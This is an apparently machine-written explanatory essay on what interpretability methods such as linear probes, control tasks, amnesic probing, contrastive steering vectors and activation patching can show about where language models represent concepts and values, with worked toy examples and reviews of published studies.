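# What activation-based attribution methods can establish about where concepts and values are represented in neural networks

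## Where a concept could be in a language model, and what "represented here" can mean

A language model is a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next. As it processes a prompt, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which researchers can record and overwrite. Activation-based attribution methods do this to find the part of a network that represents a concept, such as the grammatical number of a noun, the truth of a statement or the wrongness of an act. Some experiments compare activations on contrasting prompts, some train a small classifier to predict the concept from the activations, and others copy, remove or add activations and observe how the output changes.

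A developer who knew where a model represented a concept such as honesty could monitor that place or try to change it. Several groups now claim to have located moral and other values in models. But "where" and "represents" are both loose terms, and two studies can report that a model represents a concept in its middle layers based on quite different evidence.

### One prompt through a transformer

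Nearly all current language models are transformers. To process the prompt "Stealing from a friend is", software first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose each word here is one token, giving five tokens. The model then looks up a vector for each token. In OLMo-2 1B, a small open model from the research institute Ai2, this vector is a list of 2,048 numbers. Each of the model's 16 layers takes the vector at each token position and adds to it. The running total is the residual stream, which many papers call the hidden state.

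A layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. Attention heads carry information between positions. At "is", a head gives a weight to every position up to and including its own, mixes information from those positions in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the stream at "is". Without heads, no information about "Stealing" could reach the last word. The MLP block works on one position at a time and consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a number from the stream, called its activation value, multiplies its own fixed output vector by that number, and adds the result to the stream.

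After the last layer, the model compares the final vector at "is" with one vector for every token in the vocabulary, which gives each token a score called a logit. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, and "wrong" would presumably get a high probability. Models also rescale the stream at various points, which will matter below.

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* divides a model's processing in two at a chosen point. The layers below that point produce a vector, and the layers above it turn the vector into an output. Most questions about representation are then about how the upper layers use that vector.

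### Five kinds of answer to "where?"

A direction is a vector in the same space as the activations, and the projection of an activation onto it is how far the activation extends along it. For example, in a stream of three numbers instead of 2,048, the activation might be (3, 1, 2) and the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). Because the direction has length 1, the projection is the sum of the entry-by-entry products, 1.8 + 0 + 1.6 = 3.4. A second activation, (1, 4, 0), has a projection of only 0.6, even though one of its entries is larger than any in the first. Subtracting 3.4 times the direction from the first activation removes the direction from it, leaving (0.96, 1, −0.72), whose projection is zero.

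A researcher who asks where a concept is may accept any of these as an answer:

- A layer and token position, for example layer 10 at "is".
- A component: one attention head, or the whole MLP block of one layer.
- A neuron.
- A direction, or a subspace, which is the plane or larger space that several directions span.
- The weights, the numbers that training fixed and that stay the same for every prompt.

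An experiment usually intervenes at a site specified by a layer, a token position and a unit such as a neuron or a direction.

These answers are compatible. Suppose a direction d at layer 10 separates wrongdoing from harmless acts. The residual stream at that point is a sum, so its projection onto d is also a sum, with one term for the original token vector and one for each head and neuron that has written to that position. If a neuron has an activation of 0.5 and its output vector has a projection of 0.02 onto d, it contributes 0.01 (ignoring rescaling). Ten layers of 8,000 neurons each would contribute 80,000 such terms. So "the concept is a direction at layer 10" and "the concept involves thousands of neurons" can describe the same fact. "It is in the weights" can describe it too, since the output vectors are themselves weights. These descriptions conflict only when someone adds "and nowhere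 else" or attributes the whole sum to one neuron. Networks can also store more directions than they have dimensions, so that many concepts share the same neurons, which makes it even harder to attribute a concept to a single neuron.

### Readable, used, in control

Suppose a paper reports that a model represents wrongdoing at layer 10, on the last token. This could mean that an observer can tell from the activation whether the scene involves wrongdoing. It could mean that the model uses that information to produce its output. Or it could mean that a researcher can control related behaviour, such as whether the model condemns the act, by changing the activation.

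An invented case shows how the first can hold while the second fails. Imagine a model that reads short scenes and answers whether more than two people are present. In the three-number stream from above, a scene of theft gives (3, 1, 2) and a scene of borrowing gives (1, 4, 0). Over thousands of scenes, the projection onto the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) is above 2 for thefts and below 1 for loans, so anyone with access to the activations can tell them apart without error. But the later layers rescale the vector to length 1, read only the middle number, and answer "yes" if it exceeds 0.1. For the theft, it is 0.27. Removing the theft direction before rescaling raises it to 0.64, so the answer is still "yes". The activations contain information about theft because the prompt included words such as "stole" and no layer subtracted that information, but it plays no part in the answer.

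The same toy model shows a pitfall in the claim about control. Adding 20 times the theft direction to the first activation gives (15, 1, 18). Rescaling then shrinks the middle number, the only one the model uses to answer, to 0.04, and the answer flips to "no". The shrinkage causes the flip, but an experimenter who saw only the flip could easily conclude that the model uses the theft direction when it answers. The claim about control therefore has to concern the *related* behaviour, and an arbitrary change in the output is weak evidence for it.

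### What a linear probe can establish

Researchers usually test whether a concept is readable with a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as its input. A linear probe computes the dot product of the activation and a learned vector w, adds a constant, and converts the total into a probability. Apart from the constant and the length of w, the total is the projection of the activation onto the direction of w. To train the probe, the researcher runs the model on labelled texts, saves the activations at one site, and adjusts w and the constant until the predictions match the labels as well as possible. The researcher then scores the probe on held-out texts.

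In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this for the correctness of answers. They took 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, paired each with correct and incorrect answers, and saved the residual stream at the last token of each answer. They scored the probe by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, where 0.5 is guessing. Across 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters, the probe at the best layer scored between 0.80 and 0.97. The best layer was layer 12 of 28 in Llama-3.2-3B and the final layer in all three GPT-2 models. These are strong results about whether correctness can be read from the residual stream at a given layer. Deleting all the layers above it would not change the probe's score.

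*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) applies the same method to moral categories. It uses six categories from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that traces moral judgement to concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty. Reblitz-Richardson trained a linear probe for each category at each layer of OLMo-2 1B. Each probe had 2,049 adjustable numbers and only 64 training texts, so it could fit almost any labelling of those texts. The meaningful test is therefore its accuracy on unseen texts, of which there were 16 per category. Reblitz-Richardson also added random noise to the activations of the unseen texts to find the level at which the probe fails. This is a useful measure of how robustly one can read the category from the activations, but it still measures the probe's performance rather than the model's.

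A probe may also detect a property other than the one it was trained to detect. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, describes a study by Levinstein and Herrmann in which probes on a LLaMA model distinguished true statements from false ones with 72.2 to 97.3 per cent accuracy. When the researchers negated the statements, accuracy fell sharply, for some probes to below chance. The probes had apparently found a property that correlated with truth in the training set but not in the negated statements. Yetman thinks this is less damaging than it sounds, because an activation that tracks a correlate of truth still carries some information about truth, just as cells in the early visual cortex carry information about objects through patterns on the retina. That seems right about information, but it does little to establish whether the direction represents truth itself or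 only a correlate.

A probe's failure is also hard to interpret. Othello-GPT is a small transformer that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Linear probes could not recover from its activations whether a square was black, white or empty. Nanda and colleagues then changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player to move, and a linear probe succeeded. The activations already contained the information, but in a form that the first labels did not fit.

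### Control tasks

Even the modest claim of readability needs a check, because a flexible enough probe can learn a task on its own. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed one in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They used ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard, and the task of labelling each word's part of speech, with 45 possible labels. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and used that label throughout the corpus. If "cat" was assigned "preposition", every "cat" counted as a preposition. ELMo cannot have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised which word goes with which label. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

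A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real word-class labels and 71.2 on the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real labels, but the larger one did nearly as well on the random labels. In a harder task, finding the word on which each word in a sentence depends, the larger probe scored slightly higher on the random version (93.0) than on the real one (92.3). Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity on word classes to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by a tenth of a point.

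The comparison of layers matters most for locating a concept. The linear probe for word class was 97.2 per cent accurate on ELMo's first layer and 96.6 per cent on its second, but its selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to recognise from the first layer, so the probe can rely on memorised words there. If so, using accuracy alone to locate word class would identify the wrong layer.

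*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike any language task, because it always gives "love" the same label, whereas in real English the word is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. It adds that the best possible model for the control task is a pure memoriser. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe made from a learned prompt reached 74.48 per cent on random word labels. That would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but other tests in the paper had suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that success on random labels is due to the probe alone. Representations that make words easy to identify also help with that task.

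*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) still uses the original control task, applying it to word classes in African languages, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents selectivity as the baseline for probes. Other researchers have adapted the idea to guard against different shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will work when patched into another run. Early states work more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by using position alone. One control therefore gives all the states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the true labels among the states at a position. All 50 probes beat the shuffled-label control, by an average of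 0.284 in AUC for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The better lesson to take from control tasks seems to be that researchers should identify which easy cue could produce the score and design the control around it.

### Amnesic probing

None of these controls shows whether the model uses the information. Testing that requires removing the information and then running the rest of the model. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing* with BERT, a transformer that predicts words from the context on both sides. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, removed the probe's directions from the activations, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.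 Before any removal, BERT predicted 94 per cent of the words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Words correct after removal (%) | Words correct after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine word class | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse word class | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
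| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe can identify phrase boundaries with about 84 per cent accuracy, yet removing the information about them does not make the model worse at predicting words. Across the six properties they tested, Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between how accurately a probe reads a property and how much removing that property worsens word prediction.

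The evidence that BERT *does* use a property is stronger for some properties than for others. The evidence for coarse word class is good, since removing that property lowers performance by 32 points, while removing random directions lowers performance by fewer than 5. When Elazar and colleagues gave the removed labels back to the model as extra input and retrained its last step, performance recovered for both kinds of word class. The evidence for dependency labels is weaker, because removing them means removing 738 directions from activations that have only 768 dimensions, and removing that many random directions also destroys nearly everything.

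In this first experiment, BERT could see the words it had to predict. When the researchers hid them, as in BERT's training, accuracy started at 57 to 58 per cent. It fell to 4.67 per cent after both the real and the random removal of dependency labels, so by the paper's own standard there is no evidence that BERT used them. Removing phrase boundaries now lowered accuracy by only 0.8 and 1.5 points, but these drops were larger than those from the random controls. It is therefore safer to call phrase boundaries "barely used" than "unused". This also applies to only one site, and the model may have used phrase boundaries in an earlier layer, as Elazar and colleagues themselves suggest.

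Later research has kept the sequence of reading, removing and measuring, along with the comparison with random directions, but has questioned the removal. Harding points out that the procedure guards only against linear probes, so a non-linear one may still recover the property, and that it can also damage other properties whose directions overlap with the one removed. Sometimes the measuring step is also missing. Cho and colleagues erase the correctness direction, observe that detection falls to chance, and call the direction necessary. The detector's failure shows that the erasure worked, but not that the model needed the direction for anything. They do measure behaviour in their steering experiment, where adding the direction while Qwen2-7B was answering shifted its rate of false answers by 9.1 percentage points.

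In Othello-GPT, reading and intervention agree. Yetman describes how Nanda and colleagues added a vector that changed one square from "yours" to "mine", after which the model predicted moves that fitted the altered board. But the model does not always use its representation of the board. Late in a game, when almost every empty square is a legal move, it often reaches its prediction before it has computed the board.

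### Philosophical conditions for representation

Philosophers of cognitive science have long asked what distinguishes a representation from a mere trace. Harding makes three widely held conditions for representation testable. The conditions apply to the pattern of activations at a site across all of a task's inputs, because a single vector carries information only in relation to the others.

The pattern must carry **information** about the property. Harding measures this as mutual information, I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), which is the uncertainty about the property Z minus the uncertainty that remains once the activation h is known. A probe's expected loss is never lower than that remaining uncertainty, so a successful probe gives a lower bound on the information.

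The objection is that something can easily carry information about a thing without representing it. In Yetman's example, a street map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the printing works, but nobody would say that it represents the ink. Harding can agree, because she does not claim that carrying information is enough for representation. The objection does count against any study whose only evidence is a probe.

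The system must **use** the information to perform the task. The ideal test is an intervention that makes every plausible probe for the property less certain and leaves the probes for all other properties unchanged. The output should then get worse *in an expected way*. Suppose a model must continue "the man with the children" and assigns 99 per cent probability to "is" and 1 per cent to "are". If the site encodes whether the subject is singular, removing that information should push both towards 50 per cent. A switch to 99 per cent "was" and 1 per cent "were" would not be the expected change, because the model would still be treating the subject as singular.

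Yetman objects that this definition ties representation to a task. Having the map explains how its owner gets from the station to the shopping centre, but also how she gets anywhere else in the city, so a definition that mentions one route at a time leaves out most of the explanation. He would instead require robust behaviour related to the property in general. The restriction to a task seems sensible for experimenters, provided that the conclusion names the task. Negative results are a more practical problem. If two parts of a network would each suffice for the behaviour, removing one changes nothing, even though the model was using both. Researchers also cannot check all other properties, and Harding accepts that they will have to settle for a finite list.

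**Misrepresentation.** It must be possible for the activation to be wrong about an input. Harding's example is a version of BERT, trained to judge grammar, that rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", perhaps because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. Researchers can test this by shifting the activation until the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, changing nothing else, and checking whether the model now accepts the sentence. If it does, the model had wrong information about the word's class rather than none.

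Yetman would drop this condition because a system can fail with an accurate representation or succeed with a partly inaccurate one. A person who holds an accurate map upside down reliably gets lost, while a map that is right only about the motorways works perfectly for someone who drives only on motorways. A forum post, *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, raises a deeper worry. If a model's task is to predict the next token, and it predicts well, it is unclear by what standard its internal state is mistaken. Harding specifies the task and how to measure a good output, so on her account the researcher sets the standard. That may not satisfy a philosopher of mind, but the test is still useful for engineering, because a correction that repairs an error is informative regardless of who defined the error.

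Few published experiments test more than one or two of these conditions.

| Experiment | What the researcher measures | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, with a suitable control task | Accuracy on unseen texts | Information |
| Removal of a direction, then another probe | Whether the concept is still readable | Information (whether the removal worked) |
| Removal of a direction, then the rest of the model | Change in the output | Use |
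| Patching from a prompt that differs only in the concept | Change in the output | Use |
| Steering | Change in the related behaviour | Control; use only if the shift is of ordinary size and spares other properties |
| Correction of the activation on inputs that the model gets wrong | Improvement in the output | Misrepresentation |

Patching copies an activation from one run into another. Its apparent advantage over the other methods is that the model itself produced the replacement activation. Harding notes that patching relies on the assumptions that the two prompts differ only in the property being studied and that the model represented this property correctly on the prompt that supplies the replacement. Such pairs are easy to write when the property is the gender of a pronoun, but it is much less clear how to construct them for most other concepts.

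## Contrasting activations between two sets of prompts

A researcher can also look for a concept without training a classifier. The method is to write one set of prompts that involve the concept and another set that do not, record the activation h at the same site for every prompt, and subtract one average from the other:

v = mean(h on positive prompts) − mean(h on negative prompts)

The result, v, is a contrastive vector. Researchers treat it as evidence of where a model represents something and also use it to change the model's behavior.

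Researchers have mostly used this method to try to control models. Turner and colleagues' activation addition and Zou and colleagues' representation engineering, both from 2023, change a model's output by modifying its activations while it generates text. Rimsky and colleagues' contrastive activation addition computes v from a dataset of paired answers and adds it to the residual stream. Chen and colleagues' persona vectors (2025) apply the same subtraction to character traits. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the extraction is automatic and needs only a plain-language description of the trait.

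Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives a typical example. A prompt offers the model a choice between (A) 100 dollars after a week and (B) 10 dollars now. One copy of the prompt ends with "B", the impatient answer, and the other with "A". For 250 such pairs, Braun recorded the residual stream at that last letter in layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat, then averaged the differences between the two copies. The resulting vector is meant to capture impatience.

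### What averaging removes

Suppose the residual stream had only three numbers, measuring how honest, polite and long a text is. (Real streams have no labelled axes, which is why researchers need methods like this one.) A researcher looking for honesty writes four pairs of replies, each with one honest and one dishonest reply. Subtracting the dishonest reply's activations from the honest reply's gives (1, 2, 0), (1, 2, 1), (1, 2, −1) and (1, 2, 0). The honest reply is longer in one pair and shorter in another, so length averages out. But the researcher happened to write every honest reply more politely, so the mean difference, (1, 2, 0), includes politeness as well as honesty.

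The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine between v and the honesty axis is 1/√5, or about 0.45, while the cosine between v and the politeness axis is about 0.89. The researcher has therefore found a vector that mostly represents politeness, and adding a thousand more pairs in the same style would not change it.

Using more pairs reduces the effect of random differences. Braun compared vectors from small samples with a reference vector from 500 pairs, for 36 datasets that each target a different behaviour. With 100 pairs, most vectors had a cosine above 0.9 with the reference, and with 150 pairs, most were above 0.95. These figures slightly overstate the agreement, because the small samples came from the same 500 pairs. A stable vector can also still mainly represent an unintended difference between the two sets of prompts,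 such as politeness.

### Scoring one neuron at a time

If h lists the neuron activations in an MLP block, each entry of v is one neuron's mean difference in activation between the two sets of prompts. Applying a cut-off to these differences, such as the top 1 per cent, gives a set of supposed "honesty neurons".

Ranking neurons by the raw difference in mean activation is risky because neurons vary widely in scale. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) cites earlier findings that some "outlier" neurons have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer. Suppose an ordinary neuron has a real difference of 1 between the two sets of prompts and a standard deviation of 0.5 within each set, while an outlier has no real difference but a standard deviation of 10. With ten prompts in each set, chance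 alone will typically give the outlier a difference of about 4.5 in either direction, so it can easily outrank the ordinary neuron.

A t-value corrects for this by dividing the difference by its standard error:

t = (mean₊ − mean₋) / √(s₊²/n₊ + s₋²/n₋)

Here s is the standard deviation within a set and n is the number of prompts in it. The ordinary neuron now has a t-value of about 4.5, and the outlier typically has a t-value of about 1. Multiplying all of a neuron's activations by 20 doesn't change its t-value.

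### From a difference to a location

The inference "these activations differ, so the concept is here" needs at least four premises:

1. The two sets of prompts differ only in the concept.
2. The activations would also differ on new prompts of the same two kinds.
3. If an activation depends on the concept, the model uses it to represent the concept.
4. The difference is particular to this site.

The subtraction itself tests none of them.

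Other consistent differences between the two sets of prompts, such as cue words, can also affect v. If every prompt in a moral set contained "should" and no control prompt did, v would include the model's response to that word. In Braun's pairs, the two copies end in different letters. If "B" were always the impatient answer, the vector would partly represent "B rather than A". Balancing the letters across the dataset makes this difference average out, but it does not remove the model's own bias towards certain letters. Braun reports a finding by Tan and colleagues that models are biased towards particular answer tokens, which partly explains why adding such vectors has unreliable effects even when the training data are balanced.

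Established sets of prompts have similar problems. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) borrowed several from neuroscience, where researchers call such a contrast a localizer. To find units for demanding reasoning, they contrasted hard and easy arithmetic. The hard problems use numbers between 100 and 200 (151 + 192) and the easy ones use numbers up to 20 (7 + 15), so the contrast can't distinguish a unit that responds to three-digit numbers from one that responds to difficulty.

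To find units for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, they contrasted ten stories about people with false beliefs with ten about outdated records. In one false-belief story, a family leaves a game early and goes home with the wrong idea of the score. In one outdated-record story, old books describe a country as rich after it has become poor. The design is clever because both stories involve an outdated description of the world, but one is about a family and sport and the other is about books and economics. With ten stories on each side, these differences in topic may not average out.

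One way to check whether shared vocabulary explains a result is to repeat the analysis on a model that has learned the words but cannot do the task. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) did this with GPT-2, which performs at chance on the paper's reasoning tasks. In six much larger models, the paper found largely separate sets of neurons for language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. In GPT-2, it found only the division between language and the three kinds of reasoning. The vocabulary was the same, so it probably does not explain the finer divisions in the larger models.

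**Testing on the prompts used to choose the site.** A contrastive vector can separate the prompts used to compute it even when the two sets have no systematic difference. Suppose each set has ten vectors, with 4,096 entries per vector drawn at random from the same normal distribution. The contrastive vector is the difference between the two sets' means, so it includes a tenth of each vector, added for one set and subtracted for the other. When a researcher projects the same twenty vectors onto it, the gap between the sets is about 28 times the spread within each. New random vectors would show no gap on average.

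Selecting neurons has the same effect. The top 1 per cent of 131,072 units is about 1,300 units, and this many will pass the cut-off even if no unit responds to the concept. Their responses to the prompts that selected them would look strong anyway, so using a bar chart of those responses as evidence would be circular. Selecting units on one set of prompts and testing them on another avoids this problem. AlKhamissi and colleagues did this for their language units, checking their responses on separate sentences and non-words.

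**Differences the model does not use.** The amnesic probing experiments on phrase boundaries showed that a site can carry information that barely affects the output. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) reports a similar case for contrastive vectors. In Gemma-2-2B, a small trained network could recover the next item of a sequence such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday" from layer 5 with about 91 per cent accuracy. But adding a contrastive vector for the answer at layer 13 had no effect on the model's predictions, while adding one at layer 24 changed them.

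The residual stream also makes it hard to tell which layer produced a difference. A contrast at layer 20 picks up a difference that layer 3 added, unless a layer in between cancelled it.

### The dispute over "language network" neurons

The best-known use of a localizer on language models shows how hard it is to separate these problems in practice. Neuroscientists identify the human brain's language network by finding regions that respond more to sentences than to lists of non-words. AlKhamissi and colleagues gave language models 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, taken from this neuroscience research. They recorded every entry of the residual stream after every layer, which in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gives 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 "units". Hanna and colleagues call these units neurons, but they are not the MLP neurons described earlier. AlKhamissi and colleagues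 defined the model's language network as the units with the highest t-values.

They then ablated these units in ten models and measured performance on three sets of language tests. Removing the top 0.125 per cent, about 164 units in the Llama model, caused a large drop (an effect size of 0.8 standard deviations), whereas removing the same number of random units caused a small one (0.1). With 1 per cent removed, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", but with random units removed it still produced "jumps over the lazy dog". On new prompts, the selected units responded most to sentences, less to scrambled words and to grammatical nonsense, and least to scrambled non-words.

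Hanna and colleagues accept that the damage is real but dispute its cause. The ablation set activations to zero, and a unit's normal value is seldom zero, so the later layers received input unlike anything in training. The problem is worst for outlier neurons, since storing even slightly imprecise values for them severely harms performance. They argue that a method that looks for large activation differences is also especially likely to select these neurons. The localizer may therefore have found units that the model needs for every task and that have no special role in language.

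This argument relies on earlier work about outliers rather than on an inspection of the selected units, and its claim about selection seems hasty. AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units by t-value, so large activations alone would not get a unit selected. An outlier would still qualify if its activation differed slightly but consistently between sentences and non-words, which is quite possible because the two kinds of text differ in so many ways. The random controls do little to rule this out, because if a model has only a handful of outliers, a random 1 per cent of its units will usually include almost none of them. A better control would ablate units with activations of similar magnitude that do not respond more strongly to sentences.

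AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge a further difficulty with the ablation. People with damage to the brain's language areas can often still do arithmetic, which is strong evidence that those areas are specific to language. But a language model without its language units fails every test, because it cannot understand any question put to it in words. The ablation therefore cannot distinguish a language network from a set of units that the whole model needs to work.

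The method has done worse on other abilities. In the original study, ablating the selected units did more damage than ablating random ones in only three of ten models for reasoning and four of ten for theory of mind. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) reports a later, larger test on 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. It compared the top 1 per cent of units with random units and with the bottom 1 per cent.

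Removing the top units did not do significantly more damage than the controls on any of the six tests. On a mathematics test, removing the bottom units did significantly more damage than removing the top ones. On all three theory-of-mind tests, removing the units selected by the arithmetic contrast did more damage than removing those selected by the theory-of-mind contrast. Jamaa and colleagues suggest using broader sets of prompts. That might help, but units that hardly respond to a task should not matter more to it than the selected ones. Damage from zeroing activations could explain this result, whatever the units represent.

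Models may still have specialised neurons. Han and colleagues looked for them with a score that multiplies the change in a neuron's activation between two versions of a problem by an estimate of how strongly that neuron affects the answer. A contrast measures only the first factor. They selected the top 0.1 per cent of MLP neurons for each of 46 tasks and replaced their activations with those from the other version of the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 per cent on other tasks in the same domain, compared with 2.5 per cent on tasks in other domains. For language neurons, the corresponding falls were 20.4 per cent and less than 0.5 per cent. Setting the activations to zero or to their mean gave similar results.

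This is the best evidence so far that some neurons matter much more for language than for reasoning. It does not validate the original language units, because the method, the kind of unit and the models are all different. It is also unclear whether "network" is the right word. Hanna and colleagues traced the connections (the "circuit") that five models use for each of ten tasks. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the share of their combined connections that appear in both. The median overlap was 15 per cent between two grammar or vocabulary tasks and 11 per cent between one of these and a task such as comparing dates or recalling a capital city. This overlap is too small to suggest a unified language network. But the circuit for one grammar or vocabulary task performed other such tasks better than it performed the remaining tasks, so grammar and vocabulary tasks may share more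 than the overlap suggests.

### Directional agreement

An average can hide disagreement among the pairs that produced it. To measure this, let dᵢ be the difference between the two activations in pair i. Directional agreement is the average cosine between each dᵢ and v:

agreement = (1/n) Σ cos(dᵢ, v)

In the honesty example, two of the differences equal v and so have a cosine of 1 with it, and the other two have a cosine of 0.91, so the agreement is 0.96. Pairing the prompts differently would change the individual differences but not the two means, so it can change the agreement but not v.

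Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that agreement helps predict when steering will work. They computed a vector for each of the 36 datasets and added it to the residual stream while the model answered new questions. The vector moved the model away from the intended answer on about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3 per cent in the best dataset to 50 per cent in the worst. Datasets with higher agreement had larger average effects and fewer reversals. In the six datasets where steering worked best, the individual differences pointed largely the same way as v. In the six worst, they were scattered, and some were at right angles to v.

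Braun's thesis develops this result and finds that steerability is also predicted by how well the positive and negative activations separate when projected onto v. Both measures use the prompts from which the vector was computed, but the thesis ranks the datasets by their steerability on 500 other prompts, so the prediction is not circular. However, the evidence comes from one model and from multiple-choice questions. The datasets also vary in topic and answer format (some use "Yes" and "No", others "A" and "B"), which can distort comparisons between them. Billa's work gives an example. It predicts the effect of steering from how often the model's output layer, applied directly to an intermediate activation, ranks the right token first. The correlation between this measure and the effect of steering was 0.18 (not significant) across a few loosely matched groups of prompts, but between 0.86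 and 0.91, depending on the model, across 24 groups with matched templates and two possible answers each.

Agreement measures how consistent the pairs are. A consistent confound raises it just as the concept would, so high agreement is not evidence that v represents the intended concept. The honesty vector has an agreement of 0.96 because every honest reply was also more polite. If the honest reply had been more polite in two pairs and less polite in the other two, the differences might have been (1, 2, 0), (1, −2, 0), (1, 2, 0) and (1, −2, 0). Their mean is (1, 0, 0), which is exactly the honesty axis, but the agreement falls to 0.45. The choice of prompts also strongly affects the vector in real models. When Braun and colleagues built vectors for the same behaviour from the same questions but with seven different prompt formats, the cosines between them ranged from 0.07 to 0.86.

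### What a contrast supports

Even a well-run contrast, with t-values and fresh test prompts, establishes only an association between a site's activations and whatever differs between the two sets of prompts. For the theory-of-mind localizer, it would support the claim that certain units respond more to stories about mistaken people than to stories about outdated records. Calling them theory-of-mind units requires further contrasts, for example between stories about people who hold false beliefs and stories about people who are merely present. Any "value neurons" selected this way need further contrasts too. Showing that the model uses the selected units requires changing their activations without simply breaking the model.

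## Activation patching and what its score measures

Activation patching replaces activations with ones from the same model's run on a second prompt, whereas the language-unit experiments set them to zero. If the two prompts differ only in the landmark they mention, the patch changes what the model has computed about the landmark and keeps the language and the type of question the same. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend patching over ablation in most situations, partly because it tends to keep the model closer to its ordinary activations. Other papers call the technique interchange intervention, causal tracing or resample ablation.

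### The procedure

Suppose a researcher wants to know which parts of a model produce "Rome" after "The Colosseum is in", and suppose each landmark's name is one token.

1. Choose two prompts. The clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in", which the model completes with "Rome". The corrupted prompt is "The Louvre is in", which it completes with "Paris".
2. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
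3. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
4. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace the activation at one site, such as the MLP block of layer 10 at the landmark's position, with the saved one. The later layers then respond to the altered stream.
5. Score how far the output has moved from "Paris" towards "Rome".
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for every site of interest.

Copying clean activations into a corrupted run, as here, is called denoising, and it tests whether a site is sufficient for the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the site is necessary.

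In a model with 32 layers, a sweep over the residual stream at all four tokens takes 128 patched runs. Some of the results are certain in advance. Replacing the stream at "Louvre" before the first layer amounts to changing the word, so it restores "Rome" completely. Replacing the stream at "in" after the last layer does too, because the logits are computed from that vector. The runs in between are informative, for example about the layer by which information about the landmark has reached the last word. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with a coarse sweep like this, then patching single components and neurons.

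A sweep over layers creates the same selection problem as a contrast, so *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) chooses layers using one set of cases and tests them on another.

The two prompts must also line up token by token. If "Colosseum" takes four tokens and "Louvre" takes two, the fourth position holds part of a name in one prompt and "is" in the other. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) drops all pairs whose token counts differ. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score answers, instead pairs a preferred answer with a dispreferred one and, if their lengths differ, copies activations only along the length they share. This is convenient because datasets of human preferences already contain such pairs. But two freely written answers rarely have matching words at the same positions, and they differ in much more than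 quality, so the scores are hard to interpret.

### From outputs to a score

The usual measure of the output is the logit difference, here the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". Most papers then normalise it:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the score is (2 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.8. The patch has closed 80 per cent of the gap in logit difference between the corrupted and clean runs.

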